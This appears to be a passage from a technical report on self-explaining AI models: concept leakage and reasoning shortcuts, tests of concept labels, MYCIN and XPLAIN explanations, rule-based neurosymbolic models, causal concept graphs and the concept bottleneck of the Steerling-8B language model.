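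Where the extra information goes also matters. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), Parisini and colleagues accept controlled leakage about the task when the concepts are insufficient, but consider leakage between concepts always undesirable. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may encode that information in "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread. An unnamed channel beside the concepts is less dangerous, because the doctor can at least see that something is missing. If the concepts are insufficient and no others are available, Parisini and colleagues would not use a concept-based model for the task.

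### When correct answers allow wrong concepts

Leakage adds information to a concept, whereas in a reasoning shortcut the concept can stand for the wrong thing even though the system follows correct rules, as with the self-driving car that mistook pedestrians for red lights. More training data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) notes that the car can make this mistake and still classify every possible training example correctly.

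The table shows why by listing what may be on the road and how many combinations of the two concepts give the right answer. The last column gives the counts when training also includes examples from emergencies, in which the car must stop only for pedestrians.

| On the road | Normal rule | Combinations that fit | Rule in an emergency | Combinations that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | 1 | Go | 1 |
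| Red light only | Stop | 3 | Go | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | 3 | Stop | 2 |
| Both | Stop | 3 | Stop | 2 |

Under the normal rule alone, the network can assign the concepts in 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways without making a driving error, and only one of them is right. Adding emergency examples reduces the 27 to four. In all four, the network recognises pedestrians correctly, but it may still report a red light that isn't there when a pedestrian is present.

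In general, output labels can't rule out a shortcut if the network can learn another assignment of concepts that gives the same answer in every training case. Marconato and colleagues explain that whether it can depends on the rules, the training examples, the kinds of function the network can learn, and the loss. Developers can change any of these, for example by adding a task, as in the table, or by labelling the concepts directly. Labelling only pedestrians leaves the same four possibilities, while labelling both concepts in all four situations leaves one.

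Developers can also restrict the input to each part of the network. Suppose one part receives only the image of the traffic light and another only the image of the road. When neither a red light nor a pedestrian is present, the first part has to output "no red light". It receives the same image when a pedestrian steps onto the road, so its output has to stay the same. This leaves only the correct assignment, but developers must know in advance where each concept appears in the image.

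Another remedy is to require the network to rebuild the image from its concepts, so that it can't merge pedestrians and red lights into one concept. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of this remedy. In the car example, it wouldn't prevent the network from swapping the two names, since the swapped concepts contain the same amount of information. The same can happen in a program that adds two handwritten digits. Because 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3, the variables named for the left digit may end up holding the digit on the right.

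If developers can't prevent a shortcut, they may be able to make it visible. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes that a model should be uncertain about exactly the concepts that training leaves ambiguous. When a pedestrian is ahead, the car would give "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability. It would still confuse the two, but a user would know not to trust either. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent shortcuts effectively without expensive labels.

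### Four ways to test a label

The most common test measures how accurately a system predicts its concepts on new examples whose concept values are known. Low accuracy is a clear warning, but high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts mean what their labels say. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the correct values, one model still got every answer right, while the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The second model had been trained with a weaker concept loss and relied on details of its concept scores.

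Their experiment uses the second test, which corrects the concepts to see whether the answers improve. In ordinary bottleneck models, a drop in accuracy after correction is strong evidence of leakage, but an improvement doesn't rule it out. The test is even less informative for concept embedding models, because more leakage can make corrections more effective. Parisini and colleagues therefore also calculate a leakage score by comparing how much the predicted and correct concept values reveal about the answer. On eight datasets, the correlation between this score and how much correction reduced accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

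Debole and colleagues use a related measure. They rank the concepts by how closely their correct values relate to the answer, and test the least relevant first. If a simple classifier can predict the answer better from the predicted values of these concepts than from the correct ones, the predicted values must be leaking. In the sparrow example, a classifier could identify every bird from the score for "striped chest", even though the correct value would be useless.

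A third test uses data in which things that usually occur together appear separately. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) describes a network that learned digits from images in which each digit had its own colour. It got 100% of the training images right, but only 23% of the test images, where the colours no longer matched. A heat map correctly highlighted the digit, so it didn't reveal that colour was the problem. For the self-driving car, engineers could collect photographs of pedestrians on streets without traffic lights and check whether "red light" stays off. This can expose a shortcut that ordinary test data would not, but only if someone suspects which two things the network has confused.

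Finally, people who haven't seen the label can look at examples that activate a concept and name what they have in common. If most of them say "red light" for a concept that also responds to pedestrians, the examples were probably too similar. This is more likely when only the strongest examples are shown. In the sparrow model, the strongest examples would all be song sparrows with bold stripes, and people would confirm the label. Including examples with scores around 0.6 gives people a chance to notice that the score also separates the species, though they might need to know birds well.

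### Models with machine-made concept labels

These tests matter most for models whose concept labels came from a vision-language model, because there are often no human labels to compare them with. Debole and colleagues tested three methods for building such models on datasets that did have human labels. They gave every method the experts' own list of concepts, so a badly chosen list can't explain the results. Accurate concepts could still have leakage or contain information about other concepts.

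The "label-free" bird model in their later work is an extreme case because it predicts species well even though its concept scores are worse than chance. The information about the species must have reached the predictor in a way that has little to do with the labels' meanings. Parisini and colleagues suspect that the vision-language model's embeddings carry it. These systems also train the predictor on the encoder's scores, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with the digits.

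Adding a few human labels also made the concepts better calibrated, so a concept with a score of 0.6 is present closer to 60% of the time. Calibration helps users decide which concepts to check, but it doesn't prevent leakage. If stripes are harder to recognise on a Lincoln's sparrow, a perfectly calibrated score will still be lower for that species, and a predictor can learn to use the difference.

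## How can a conclusion be traced through relations between concepts?

Even if every concept matches its label, a person still needs to know how the concepts led to the conclusion. Tracing this was easier in the 1970s, when programmers wrote both the concepts and the rules by hand. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, could replay the rules it had used. Its critics then showed how much such a replay leaves out.

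### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN stored medical knowledge as if-then rules. In one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, that is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the experts believed the conclusion if the conditions definitely held. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity, then tried to establish their conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor.

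*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. Question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed three established facts (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and the rule it was trying to apply. Under that rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there would be evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

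The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN explained that it needed the category to identify the organism. The doctor then used the HOW command to ask where two of the three facts had come from. MYCIN cited rule 27 for the fact about oxygen. For the staining result, it answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

These answers came from a record called the history tree. For each goal, it stored the rules MYCIN had tried, whether they had succeeded, and if not, which condition had failed. WHY moved up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion by finding the rules that would have led there and reporting what had blocked them. Programmers built all the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with a template for translating it into English, so nobody had to write an explanation for each rule.

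By the definition used here, MYCIN explained itself, since its answers consisted of the rules and facts it had used to reach its conclusions.

### What a replay of the rules leaves out

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The explanations helped them surprisingly little. One rule, for instance, bars MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN can cite this rule but can't give the reason for it, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows only the rule can't judge whether to break it in an emergency, when stained teeth might be the lesser harm.

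MYCIN also had no record of why it took steps in a particular order. It checked whether a patient had meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial because an expert had listed the conditions that way. The order of the rules meant even less, since MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason might be that the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule number 543.

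Even a single condition can be misleading. One rule applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only because the experts assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but a student could easily mistake it for a medical risk factor.

Clancey argues against writing more detailed rules that include the causes, because doctors can't observe many of the steps between a cause and a symptom, and experts don't go through them in ordinary cases. When asked to justify their own rules, doctors often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. There is also no natural place to stop adding detail, since a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds.

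Clancey would instead store the justification separately and connect it to something the student already understands. A demonstration program did this for MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the general course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms.

Such a justification explains why experts wrote the rule, but MYCIN does not use it to reach a decision. The program would give the same advice if someone deleted the justification or replaced it with a false one. The justification therefore needs its own checks, because a correct replay of the rules is no evidence that it is right.

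### How XPLAIN recorded the reasons

Swartout (1983) makes a similar criticism in *XPLAIN*, comparing such programs to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His example is the Digitalis Advisor, a program that helped doctors set the dose of a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts.

For a patient with a severe thyroid deficiency, the program's replay showed that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added the condition to a third list. Every step was accurate, but most were bookkeeping, and the replay did not make clear that the program was lowering the dose, or why.

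Programmers can write explanations in advance and store them beside the code. Swartout points out that the two may no longer match if someone changes the code but not the text. XPLAIN avoided this by having an automatic programmer write the Digitalis Advisor and record how it did so.

The automatic programmer used two collections of knowledge written by people. The domain model contained medical facts. For example, too little potassium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The domain principles contained methods. One was to look for any finding that adds to a danger of the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it.

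The automatic programmer matched this principle against the facts, identified two such findings, low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. It saved every step from the general goal of administering digitalis to the finished instructions. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN followed this record to explain the danger to the heart. When the doctor then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer noting the similarity.

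These reasons are more closely tied to the program's behaviour than Clancey's, because the automatic programmer used them to write the program. If someone deleted the fact about potassium and ran the automatic programmer again, the new program would no longer check for potassium. But XPLAIN couldn't justify the medical facts, and experts had to write all of them. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major parts of only one program.

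Language models could supply reasons with much less work. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, distinguish two questions: how an algorithm decided, and why its recommendation makes sense. They propose using generative AI to answer the second question, with explanations that need not come from the internal processes of the model that made the decision. Such an explanation might help a nurse decide whether to follow a recommendation, but it wouldn't be a self-explanation. If the recommendation resulted from an error, the language model could still produce a sensible medical reason for it.

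### Weighted sums of concepts

A concept bottleneck model learns the relation between the concepts and the answer during training, so people have to work it out from the trained model. If the predictor is an opaque network, the only sure way is to try every combination of concepts. Barbiero (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, a lecture at the University of Cambridge, illustrates this with a model that decides whether a car should brake. With two yes-or-no concepts, "green light" and "ambulance", four trials are enough to find that the car brakes unless the light is green and there is no ambulance. Each further concept doubles the number of trials, so the 112 bird attributes would require about 5 × 10³³.

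A weighted sum is much easier to understand. The phishing filter has only three weights and a constant:

sum = 2 × time pressure + 1.5 × attachment request − 3 × known sender − 1

Engineers can use this formula to prove things about every possible email before they install the filter. Suppose the filter blocks emails with a phishing probability above 50%, which means a sum above 0. If "known sender" is 1, the sum is highest when the other two scores are also 1, at 2 + 1.5 − 3 − 1 = −0.5. So the filter never blocks an email from a sender it scores as fully known. The same calculation shows that it never blocks an email with a "known sender" score above about 0.83.

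This proof requires fixed weights. Ji and colleagues distinguish weights that are the same for every input from those that a network computes for each one. When the weights change, as in the model of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the trace describes only the current email, so the engineers would also need to know what weights the network might compute for others. Ji and colleagues list designs that restrict these weights, including networks whose weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and others that must select a fixed number of features.

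A weighted sum with fixed weights can't make the effect of one concept depend on another. For example, no weighted sum with a cut-off can compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two concepts is present. The trace also lists the contributions without relating the concepts to each other, so a person sees that an attachment request added 1.2 points but not that it mattered because the sender was unknown.

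### Logical rules over predicted concepts

A logical rule can state such a relation directly. Suppose the filter uses the rule "phishing if there is an attachment request and not a known sender". The network gave the email from the first section 0.8 for attachment request and 0.1 for known sender. If these are probabilities and the two concepts are independent, the probability that the rule applies is

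0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Time pressure doesn't appear in the rule, so its score doesn't affect the result. When the employee corrects "known sender" to 1, the result is 0.8 × 0 = 0. After the same correction, the weighted sum still gave a probability of about 0.27 because the other concepts counted against the email.

DeepProbLog (Manhaeve et al., 2018) combines neural networks with rules that people write in advance. If several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, DeepProbLog adds up their probabilities. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits. It gives the first a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being a 5, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 3. The probability that the digits add up to 8 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, the network can learn to read digits from the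 error in the sum, without anyone labelling the individual digits.

People can check the rules of such a system before training starts. But Barbiero warns that this check doesn't show that the system is safe, because safety depends on what the concepts mean, and training can still produce a reasoning shortcut.

#### Rules that a network writes for each input

Writing rules by hand is difficult when nobody knows how the concepts relate to the answer. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) therefore use neural networks to generate the rules. Their deep concept reasoner represents each concept with a vector, as in a concept embedding model, and a score between 0 and 1. For each concept, one small network uses the vector to determine whether the concept is relevant to the answer, and another determines whether the rule should require its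 presence or absence. The system then applies the rule only to the scores.

For a picture of a banana, the concepts might be "soft", "round" and "yellow". The networks classify softness as irrelevant, roundness as required to be absent and yellowness as required to be present, which gives the rule "banana if yellow and not round". If the scores are 1 for yellow and 0 for round, the rule is fully true.

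In their experiments, Barbiero and colleagues combined scores by taking the smallest instead of multiplying them. The formula is

result = min over all concepts of max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where rᵢ is the relevance of concept i, and ℓᵢ is its score if the rule requires its presence, or 1 minus its score if the rule requires its absence. An irrelevant concept has r = 0, so its term is 1 and can't be the smallest unless all the others are 1 too. For the phishing rule, the result is min(1, 0.8, 0.9) = 0.8 instead of 0.72. The choice affects what a correction does. If the employee lowered "known sender" from 0.1 to 0, the product would rise from 0.72 to 0.8, but the minimum would stay at 0.8, because the attachment request is the weaker of the two conditions.

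Barbiero and colleagues report results up to 25% better than those of earlier interpretable concept models. They chose some tasks, including XOR, because the relation between the concepts and the answer is complicated and a simple formula would probably do badly. The system also rediscovered known rules in tests without concept labels.

The engineers can't tell from one email's rule what rule the next email will get. Barbiero and colleagues can collect the rules from all the training examples and join them with "or", which gives an overview, but a new kind of email may get a rule that isn't in the collection. So the engineers can't prove before deployment that the filter will never block a known sender.

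There is also a loophole similar to the one Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola closed with a penalty. Suppose every email has an attachment. The networks could produce the rule "phishing if there is an attachment" for the emails to be blocked and "phishing if there is no attachment" for the rest. Both rules would be easy to read and give the intended verdict, but the choice of rule would determine that verdict. Because the networks choose the rules from the vectors, any information that leaks into the vectors can influence this choice.

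#### Rules from a fixed rulebook

In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) limit the choice of rules to a rulebook that stays the same after training. The system learns the rules from data, but people can read all of them before using it. For each input, a neural network called the selector gives every rule a probability. The system applies each rule to the concept scores and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities.

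Suppose the phishing filter has learned three rules. The table shows how they apply to the email and what happens when the employee sets "known sender" to 1.

| Rule | Selector's probability | Result | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment request and not known sender | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Time pressure and not known sender | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Time pressure and attachment request | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
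| Weighted average | | about 0.74 | about 0.07 |

The correction works because the selector gave the third rule a probability of only 0.1. With another email, it might give that rule a probability of 1, and the filter would then block a known sender. The engineers can check for this in advance by translating the rulebook into a logical formula and having a standard verification program test whether any rule the selector could choose would ever block a known sender. The program would find the third rule. If the engineers removed that rule or added "not known sender" to it, the program would confirm that the filter can't block any email from a known sender.

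Debot and colleagues also let experts add their own rules during training or prevent a concept from playing a certain role in a rule. Such a restriction could stop a hiring system from counting a concept such as gender in an applicant's favour.

Debot and colleagues prove that their system can in principle be as accurate as any neural network that gives a yes-or-no answer, whatever concepts it uses. The proof needs three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. For any input, at least one rule gives "yes" and at least one gives "no", so the selector can produce either answer by choosing a rule. But the system would then be accurate because the selector made the decision by itself, and the rules would not explain that decision.

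Debot and colleagues acknowledge this and add a training goal that favours rules resembling the concepts present in the examples. They apply it only to examples where the answer is "yes". An explanation of why the filter blocked an email should therefore describe the email reasonably well, but an explanation of why it let one through may cite a rule that has little to do with that email. Verification also offers some protection, because the check for known senders will fail if the rulebook contains a rule that is always true.

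The selector remains an unexplained network. The trace shows which rule applied and how, but not why the selector selected it over the other two. If the selector's choice changes the verdict, the trace omits part of the reasoning.

Leaving out such extra channels can reduce accuracy. *CLMN* (2025) applies a similar method to language models. One network determines whether a concept counts for or against an answer, and another determines how relevant the concept is. According to the paper, a classifier using the rules alone would perform badly because it wouldn't make full use of the features the language model computes.

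### Causal graphs among concepts

The rules described so far lead straight from the concepts to the answer, but concepts also influence each other. Barbiero gives the example of a driving model with the concept "car crash". In an ordinary bottleneck model, the concepts don't depend on each other, so telling the model about a crash changes the answer only if that concept has its own weight.

Dominici and colleagues' causal concept graph models make these connections explicit. Suppose an arrow leads from "car crash" to "ambulance" and another from "ambulance" to "brake". If a user sets "car crash" to true, the model raises its estimate for "ambulance" and becomes more likely to brake, and the trace includes "ambulance" as the intermediate step. If the user sets "ambulance" to false, the model becomes less likely to brake, but its estimate for "car crash" stays the same because the arrow leads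 from "car crash" to "ambulance".

The strength of such an influence is the causal concept effect, the difference between the average output when people set the concept to true and when they set it to false:

effect = E[brake | do(concept = 1)] − E[brake | do(concept = 0)]

The "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. In Barbiero's example, the average for braking is 0.2 when the light is set to green and 1 when it isn't, so the effect is −0.8. For the irrelevant concept "cowboy", the effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For the graph above, suppose the model estimates a 90% chance of an ambulance after a crash and a 10% chance otherwise. If the light is green and the car brakes only for ambulances, the effect of a crash on braking is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though no arrow leads directly from the crash to braking.

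Before deployment, a user can inspect the graph to see which concepts can influence the answer. If no path leads from "cowboy" to "brake", changing "cowboy" can't affect the brakes. This is a useful guarantee for a concept like gender in a hiring system, although leakage can still carry the same information through another concept.

People can draw the graph, let an algorithm infer it from data, or have the system learn it during training. Arrows that come from data may not match how the world works. Barbiero distinguishes a model that has the right causes from a model whose inference people can follow. For example, pressing the accelerator makes a car speed up, but a model that infers the pedal's position from the speed is as easy to follow as one that infers the speed from the pedal's position. The first model's graph correctly shows how it calculates, but an engineer who took it for a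 description of cars would get cause and effect backwards.

### Agents with readable knowledge

Some researchers still write most of a system's knowledge by hand, as MYCIN's developers did, and use neural networks only for certain parts. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated drone and ground vehicle that look for a man's lost keys in his apartment.

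Each robot translates the man's request into a formal language with unambiguous concepts, and reasons in that language. The plan for finding a lost object requires the robots to know what the object is, what it looks like and where its owner last saw it. The request mentions only keys, so the ground vehicle asks the man what they look like and where he last saw them. Panels on the screen show how each robot interpreted the request, what it plans to do next, and an English version of its reasoning. When the ground vehicle finds the keys, it describes their position to the drone by compass direction, but tells the man they are behind the couch.

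The panels show both the missing fact and the plan that requires it, so a viewer can see why the vehicle asked a question. The reasoning a language model writes before it answers, by contrast, may not be what produced the answer. Nirenburg and colleagues deliberately leave out the machine-learned parts, such as how the robots move and search a room, because they think users don't need explanations of these. That seems reasonable for balance but less so for searching, since if the robots missed the keys, the man would probably want to know whether they had looked under the couch.

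Nirenburg and colleagues also believe that generative AI will remain unexplainable, which is too strong given how much researchers have already learned from networks' internal activity. Their evidence is a demonstration in one apartment, with search zones they had set in advance.

### Learning rules in natural language

Because writing such knowledge by hand takes so much work, others have tried to learn it in plain language. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) did this for customer service. A language model scored 60 training dialogues from 0 to 4 on ten named dimensions, such as how far the customer's identity check had progressed. It also scored the human agents' replies on ten others, such as attention to verification. Wang fitted a linear formula to predict the reply's scores from the dialogue's, approximated the formula with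 a small decision tree, and turned each of the tree's seven branches into a written rule. The language model received these rules as instructions for answering customers.

The dialogue scores helped a simple classifier recognise what the customer wanted. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on new dialogues, compared with 0.66 for a classifier that used word frequencies. The evidence that the rules help is much weaker. The language model succeeded in 29 of 30 test dialogues with the rules and 28 with an ordinary prompt. In an earlier version, which lacked a warning against inventing facts, it succeeded in only 18 with the rules and 25 without them. The same language model also scored the replies. Wang describes the study as exploratory and doesn't claim that the rules are better.

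Another of Wang's tests used the predicted scores to pick out the human agent's actual reply from 15 candidates. On a measure where 1 means always ranking the right reply first, the formula behind the rules scored 0.284, no better than a fixed profile that ignored the dialogue (0.288). The decision tree reproduced only about 69% of the variation in the formula's predictions for the training dialogues. So the rules approximate a formula that may have learned little about which reply fits which customer.

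Rules in plain language are easy to inspect and edit, but they are instructions to the language model and don't record what it did. The model determines which conditions apply to a dialogue and how to act on them. In MYCIN, a rule whose conditions were true always led to its conclusion, whereas a language model can fail to follow a rule. A manager who reads all seven rules still won't know which of them affected a given reply.

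### How much a trace can explain

Traces also become hard to read as systems grow. With three concepts, each of which can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, there are 27 possible rules. With 112 concepts, there are about 3 × 10⁵³. If a deep concept reasoner joins the rules from thousands of training examples with "or", the result may be completely accurate but too long for anyone to understand. A good explanation has to leave out most of the trace. XPLAIN omitted what the doctor had already learned about potassium, while a user of Rörbeck's AERA example has to decide what to leave out by hand.

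Showing only some of the reasoning steps makes an explanation easier to use but can hide the important one. The safest approach is probably MYCIN's, which gave a short answer and let the doctor ask for the next step. This works only if people know which steps to question.

The numbers in a trace may be misleading. MYCIN's certainty factors resemble probabilities, but Clancey explains that many of them also reflect how important it is to consider a disease when choosing a treatment. An expert might give a high number to an unlikely infection because overlooking it would be dangerous. A doctor who read a certainty factor of 0.8 as "80% likely" would therefore misunderstand the rule.

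Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong result if the concepts aren't independent. In the phishing rule, an attachment request had a probability of 0.8 and an unknown sender 0.9. The probability of both can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8, depending on how the two are related, so 0.72 is a reasonable estimate. But if each probability were 0.5, the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The product would be 0.25, and the trace would not show the uncertainty.

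Most of these relations are statistical. Strangers who ask people to open attachments are often criminals, but some are new suppliers. When the filter blocks a supplier, a perfect trace will show that it applied the rule correctly, but not that this email is an exception. The trace still helps the employee see what to correct. NARS at least represents uncertainty by attaching a frequency and a confidence to each belief.

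Finally, a trace depends on the inputs it starts from. In MYCIN, these were the doctor's answers, so a doctor who doubted the staining result could repeat the test. In a concept bottleneck model, they are a neural network's scores, which the trace can't explain. If the network mistakes an attacker for a known sender, the guarantee that the engineers proved for known senders also protects the attacker.

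Starting facts can still be wrong when people supply them. In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the Digitalis Advisor and ask questions aloud. When the program asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, one of them hesitated because the patient's kidneys were not working normally but weren't getting better or worse. Swartout explained that "stable" included such cases. XPLAIN had no way to clear up this kind of misunderstanding, and if the user had guessed wrong, every later step would have followed correctly from a false answer.

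## Can a large language model be built to these requirements?

Most of the systems described so far choose from a limited number of answers in one narrow task. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and its text can be about anything. Developers need a list of concepts far longer than the 112 bird attributes, labels for an enormous amount of text, and a way to handle whatever the list leaves out.

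### Concept bottlenecks for text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, began with the easier problem of sorting texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. They turned small pretrained language models into concept bottleneck models without human-labeled concepts. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, giving 208–476 per dataset. A sentence-embedding model then scored how similar each text was to each concept, which took about 1.6 hours for 560,000 texts. A new layer learned to predict these scores, and a linear formula predicted the class from them. On four datasets, accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model's, and it was slightly higher on two of them.

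One to five percentage points of that accuracy come from a step that makes the concepts harder to trust. Before training, Sun and colleagues set a text's score for a concept to zero if ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a class other than the text's own. For example, a news article about a football club's debts might belong to the class "business", so its score for "professional football", a concept proposed for the class "sport", would be zero. The layer is therefore trained partly to predict the text's class instead of whether the concept is present.

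Sun and colleagues also built a version that writes text. It has an unnamed channel alongside the concepts, because no short list covers everything needed to write a sentence. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of such designs by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), explains that information about the concepts is removed from this channel by adversarial training, in which one network is typically trained to detect the information and another to hide it. The concepts were still narrow. For news, they were categories such as world, sport, business and technology.

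### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues wanted concept labels for 1.5 trillion tokens of training text, far more than people could label, so they built a largely automatic system called Atlas.

The labels came from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, which were cut into 44 million short passages. A language model from the company Mistral gave each passage 10–15 free-form tags. For a passage about catching rare Pokémon, these included "gaming", "streaks" and "random-generation". This produced 14 million different tags, many nearly identical, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The Mistral model rated how coherent each group was. About 17,000 failed, and the model wrote a name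 and a one-sentence description for each of the others. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, 33,732 labels remained. Nearly all describe content, and about 80 describe tone.

A smaller model, the annotator, learned to assign these labels and applied them to the whole training text. Its labels often fit loosely. The Mistral model rated them on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present, and the average on new passages was 2.94. In small samples from earlier stages, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

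Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people understand the library's names. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in its passages. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words in those passages but one in 100,000 overall has a "lift" of 100. Nine people saw only these lists, named the concept and rated how coherent the words were. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%.

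Eight people then rated several names for 34 of the concepts, from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The library's labels averaged 3.98, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or lower, so the participants weren't just approving every plausible name. A library label outscored a human-written one in about 62% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

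This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of words at least as well as a person. But the participants compared names with words from the training text and never saw what Steerling-8B computes. To check the model itself, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each concept makes most likely and had the Mistral model rate how well they match the label. The average was 3.77 out of 5. Since the same Mistral model had written the tags and named the concepts, its ratings may not reveal its own mistakes. None of the paper's measures directly tests for leakage.

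### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and fills in the most probable first. For each position, 32 layers turn the available text into a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state h. In an ordinary model, the output layer multiplies h by a list of weights W_y to get the score of each possible token y. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which splits h into three parts:

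h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part comes from the named concepts:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

Each concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a direction Kᵢ, a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model finds during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones.

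Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose the model is filling the gap in "Never share your … by email". The breakdown for "password" might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account security (named) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
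| Email (named) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All unnamed concepts | | | 2.5 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
| Score | | | 5.3 |

If an engineer sets "account security" to 0 and keeps everything else the same, the score falls by exactly 1.8, to 3.5.

Steerling-8B can also indicate which words in the prompt mattered. Hiding a word is a valid intervention because the model was trained on texts with hidden words. But Madsen and colleagues use a gradient method that also tests intermediate points between the hidden and the visible word, and the model never trained on such blends. A third tool uses another model's embeddings to find training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the output.

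### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first measures how well the model fills in the hidden tokens, as in any diffusion language model.

The concept loss compares the named concepts with the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so training doesn't specify which token expresses the concept. The model therefore combines the activations at the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

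1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss pushes this number towards 1 if the annotator assigned the concept, and towards 0 otherwise.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to match h minus the contribution the named concepts would make if they matched their labels exactly. If the unnamed concepts reached this target and the named concepts matched their labels, the residual would be zero.

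The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts to discourage them from encoding the same information. But like concept whitening, it deals only with linear relations. The measure worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, which suggests the two parts overlapped more afterwards.

Training supports these losses in two other ways. It randomly drops some of the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, it also replaces the predicted named concepts with the annotator's labels, always at first and later about half the time. In a small experiment, phasing out the labels completely during the main training stage lowered the score for how well concepts matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6. Madsen and colleagues therefore phased them out only in a shorter second stage, where the model had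 to learn to work without them. From then on, the language-modelling loss could again reward hidden information in the concepts.

### What the exact sum does and doesn't guarantee

The three parts always add up to h, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. They would add up even if the concept activations were random, so only the training pressure makes the breakdown informative.

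This also means that the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the split, so removing the concept module after training wouldn't change the text the model produces. The phishing filter, by contrast, can't produce a verdict without its concept scores. Steerling-8B's concepts are part of its computation only in the weak sense that training has shaped the hidden state so that they can describe most of it.

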